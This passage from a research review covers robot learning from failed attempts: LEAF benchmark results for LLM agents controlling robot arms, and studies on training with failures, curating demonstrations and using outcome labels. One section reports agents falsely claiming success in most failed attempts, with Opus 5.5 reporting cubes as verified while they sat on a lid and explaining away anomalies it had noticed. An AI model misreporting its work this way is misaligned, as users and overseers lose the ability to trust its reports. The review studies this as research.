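The policies did almost as badly in scenes they had trained on. DM0.5-MEM, the best of them on the first attempt, solved 11 of 62 such instances (18%). In the failures that Xie and colleagues inspected, the robot drifted slightly off course and couldn't get back. This looks like compounding error, since the starting scene was familiar and the robot's own movements took it off course.

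### Can reasoning replace demonstrated recoveries?

In slow tabletop work, a model can often recover from its mistakes without being shown how. GPT-6 Astra kept hold of the object on only 40% of its first grasps, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, but the two had similar first-attempt success because Astra repaired its slips twice as often. Nobody had shown Astra how to make these repairs on LEAF's tasks, although its general training may well have included descriptions of people fixing similar problems.

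The simulation also pauses while an agent reasons, and GPT-6 Astra processed an average of 4.3 million tokens (pieces of text or image) per run. A wet plate slipping out of a gripper would hit the floor long before an agent could respond, so fast recoveries still have to come from the policy or controller that moves the arm.

Traps were harder, mainly because the agents didn't work out the cause. Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts from eight tasks involving misjudged shape or physics. They gave fresh agents one retry each, with different amounts of information.

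| Information about the failed attempt | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| The measured error as well | 53% | 25% | 50% |
| The hidden cause as well | 93% | 61% | 71% |
| A working repair as well | 83% | 58% | 86% |

Opus 5.5 did no better when given a repair than when given only the cause, so it could usually devise a fix once it knew what was wrong. The moment when someone discovers the cause is therefore especially valuable in a recording. Editors tend to cut that moment from tutorials, and EgoRecovery's staged clips begin after it.

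Without the cause, agents tended to repeat their choice with a small adjustment. In 15 of the 17 cases where a stack had collapsed because of the empty carton, the next attempt also collapsed. In 36 attempts at the task with the clear lid, no agent removed the lid.

The lid also led to false claims of completion. In one run, Opus 5.5 was lowering a cube towards the box when the arm stopped early. In its written reasoning, it attributed the stop to the floor of the box, and it later reported the cubes as verified while two of them sat on top of the lid. On this task and another with a visually subtle failure, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the model had noted something odd in its reasoning and explained it away. Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 0% to 13% when it was instructed to check every goal, compared with 88%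 when it was told the cause of the failure.

Agents also lost track of work they had already finished. In the 13 tasks where LEAF logs each step, GPT-6 Astra undid an earlier step in about half of its attempts, for example by knocking a block off its mark. The agents restored all the undone steps in at most a third of such attempts.

Memory of earlier attempts helped considerably. Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt on 57 of the instances that reset. The table shows how many of these it solved with two more attempts.

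| Record of earlier attempts | Instances solved, of 57 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Camera images and the verdict | 22 |
| The robot's position and status reports as well | 29 |
| The agent's own commands, notes and reasoning as well | 36 |

Images alone provided only part of the benefit. The same may be true of video of failures, although the images tested were stills of the robot's own attempts rather than footage of a person.

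Written advice also helped substantially. Xie and colleagues gave another agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, a short set of rules: test an assumption with a small reversible movement, recheck finished steps, and change a decisive choice after a failure. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90% without any demonstrations. Its first-attempt success rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, a difference of six instances, which could be chance.

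### Failed attempts with an outcome label

LEAF's agents produced 2,260 failed runs and 1,043 successful ones, so Xie and colleagues tested whether the failures could help train a policy. They added "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction during training, and always used the success label when running the robot. They used the same amount of training as for the policies trained on successes alone.

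| Policy | New instances solved within three attempts, of 31 | Training instances solved within three attempts, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 → 3 | 14 → 5 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 → 2 | 13 → 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 → 1 | 14 → 6 |

The first figure in each pair is for successes alone and the second is for successes and failures together. The counts are small, but all six fell. First-attempt success also fell in five of six comparisons and rose from two instances to three in the sixth.

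With a fixed amount of training, every failed run replaces a successful one. If the training mix resembled the full collection, about two-thirds of it was failures. One label for the whole run also marks every good grasp in a failed attempt as a failure, which RECAP's labels avoid. The experiment is good evidence against adding large numbers of failures with one label each, but it doesn't rule out more careful uses of them.

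Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, tested training on failed demonstrations with a simulated arm that lifts a cube. Adding 50 failed demonstrations to 50 successful ones barely changed an ordinary policy's result, from 71.0% to 71.6%. They then gave each demonstration a small adjustable code and used the outcome labels to make the network attend to different things in successes and failures. During operation, the robot used the code of a successful demonstration with a similar starting image.

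This version scored 74.2% with no failures and 77.8% with all 50. It scored 79.4% with only the ten failures most similar to successes, but 71.8% with only the ten least similar. Near misses probably help because they show which small difference matters, as CureWM's matched pairs did for world models. The 1.6-point gap between using ten near misses and using all 50 failures is small enough to be chance, and Miyamoto and colleagues tested only this one simple task.

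### Clumsy demonstrators

Doubts about imperfect data go back further. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of tasks and recordings that researchers still use. Six people of varying skill teleoperated simulated robots, and the researchers grouped them into three pairs, labelled "better", "okay" and "worse". The worse operators took longer to finish, and weaker demonstrations can include mistakes such as missed grasps.

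The researchers compared plain behaviour cloning with a version that has a memory of recent observations. The table gives their results for fitting a square nut over a rod.

| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations by better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus 100 by okay operators | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus 100 by worse operators | 46.7% | 73.3% |

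The clumsy demonstrations hurt the plain policy but helped the policy with memory almost as much as the okay demonstrations did. One possible reason is that the plain policy, like NitroGen, can't distinguish a second try from a first. Demonstrations by skilled operators still seemed better. With 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, the policy with memory reached 84.0%.

A second robomimic dataset contains real failures. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator put a can in a bin once and threw it outside the bin once. Cloning with memory succeeded in 70% of trials after training on this mixture, compared with 99% after training on 100 demonstrations by the better operators. Three methods that could also use the outcome of each attempt scored 6%, 45% and 75%. The problem should have been easy for those methods, because the labels were correct and the pairs closely matched.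 The poor results in 2021 were partly due to the learning methods, and newer ones such as RECAP make better use of such labels.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Developers who want clean data still have to decide what counts as clean. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, judge a demonstration by its effect on the robot's success instead of by how good it looks. They train a policy, run it between 25 and 100 times and record each outcome R as 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate I, which is how much training on a particular demonstration raised the probability of the actions in each run. Apart from a scaling factor, the demonstration's score is

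average of R × I over all the runs.

A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low score. The developer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trains again. (*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence estimates of this kind to select robot demonstrations.)

How much data to remove depended on the task. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the robomimic demonstrations were enough. For passing a hammer between two arms, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, with help from an additional quality score, beat a published policy trained on all of them. But for fitting the square nut, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, even though the dataset included demonstrations by the least skilled operators.

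Clean-looking demonstrations can also be the wrong ones to keep. In another test, Agia and colleagues had a real robot tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. The robot slid the bin in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Training on demonstrations selected for their effect on success raised the rate from zero to between 84% and 88%. Selecting by quality score favoured the more uniform sliding demonstrations, so the resulting policies kept sliding the bin.

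The altered bin is much like one of LEAF's traps, and only the less tidy strategy worked. Someone choosing takes for a tutorial might well prefer the smooth slide. Dataset builders who filter for smoothness run a similar risk. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), which describes a platform for collecting robot data, treats hesitation as a defect, much as the pause filters for web video do.

*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) trained a VLA on movements produced by programs that an AI agent wrote to perform simulated tasks. The success rate was 0% with the original recordings and 95% after several processing steps. The developers suspect that the original movements were so smooth and repetitive that the policy had no guidance once it drifted. However, the last processing step cut the recordings from 120 to 110 and still improved the results. Variety and selection can both help, and a demonstration can add useful variety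 without containing a failure.

### Labels, proportions and corrections

Labels seem to matter most when developers add a lot of data that varies in quality. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the model's labels for speed, quality and mistakes contribute. They ranked their recordings of people teleoperating robots to fold laundry, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added weaker recordings with labels, but it could get worse if they left the labels out.

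This is the best counterexample to LEAF's result. Labels may have worked here because they were more detailed than LEAF's and because the model was trained from the start to use them. Another possible reason is that even the weaker laundry recordings mostly showed successful folds, whereas LEAF's failures often came from following a plan that could never work.

When a recording shows a good movement paired with the wrong instruction, correcting the instruction can be better than deleting the recording. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looks for recordings in which the robot did something other than the written instruction. A policy trained on all the recordings succeeded in 73.8% of trials. Removing the mismatched recordings raised this to 78.8%, and rewriting their instructions instead raised it to 90.0%.

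A recording of an error is more useful if it also shows the correction, but the error is still unsafe to copy. *RePO-VLA* (2026) tested this with a robot folding a towel.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% |
| With raw recordings of failures and recoveries | 0% |
| With those recordings cut into slices first | 40% |
| With the full set of recordings, without value labels | 20% |
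| With the full set of recordings and value labels | 70% |

The value labels, which give less weight to actions leading up to a failure, also raised success under deliberately difficult conditions from 20% to 70%. All the rates are multiples of ten, so each may come from only a few trials, but the drop to zero is a clear warning against adding raw recordings without preparation.

The ratio of mistakes to recoveries in the data may explain part of that drop. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a review of a robotics competition, reports one team's observation that mistakes can fill much of an imperfect demonstration while the recovery takes up very little. A policy trained on the whole recording is then trained more on the mistake than on the recovery. Deleting the recording loses both, so the review recommends keeping or removing individual segments.

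Finer judgements aren't automatically better, though. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) scored each phase of a task with the measure that suited that phase best, then used the scores to choose demonstrations. Of the three strategies tested, this was the worst on two of the three tasks and wasn't the best on the third. The experiment didn't cut mistakes out of demonstrations, so it didn't test the review's proposal.

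The strongest evidence is for training on corrections of the robot's own errors. *I3L* (2026) adds either corrections or an equal number of ordinary demonstrations to the same starting data, a comparison that was missing for RECAP. Across eight tasks, 100 extra demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points, and 100 corrections collected while the policy was running raised it by 68.3.

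*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) found a smaller advantage on real robots, where corrective demonstrations gave a success rate 8.9% higher in relative terms than standard ones. Its dataset also records what went wrong in 124,354 robot runs. In simulation, using that information to choose which successful demonstrations to train on gave a 16.7% relative improvement over choosing at random. A developer can therefore use failures to identify which situations need better examples, without training the policy to imitate the failed actions.
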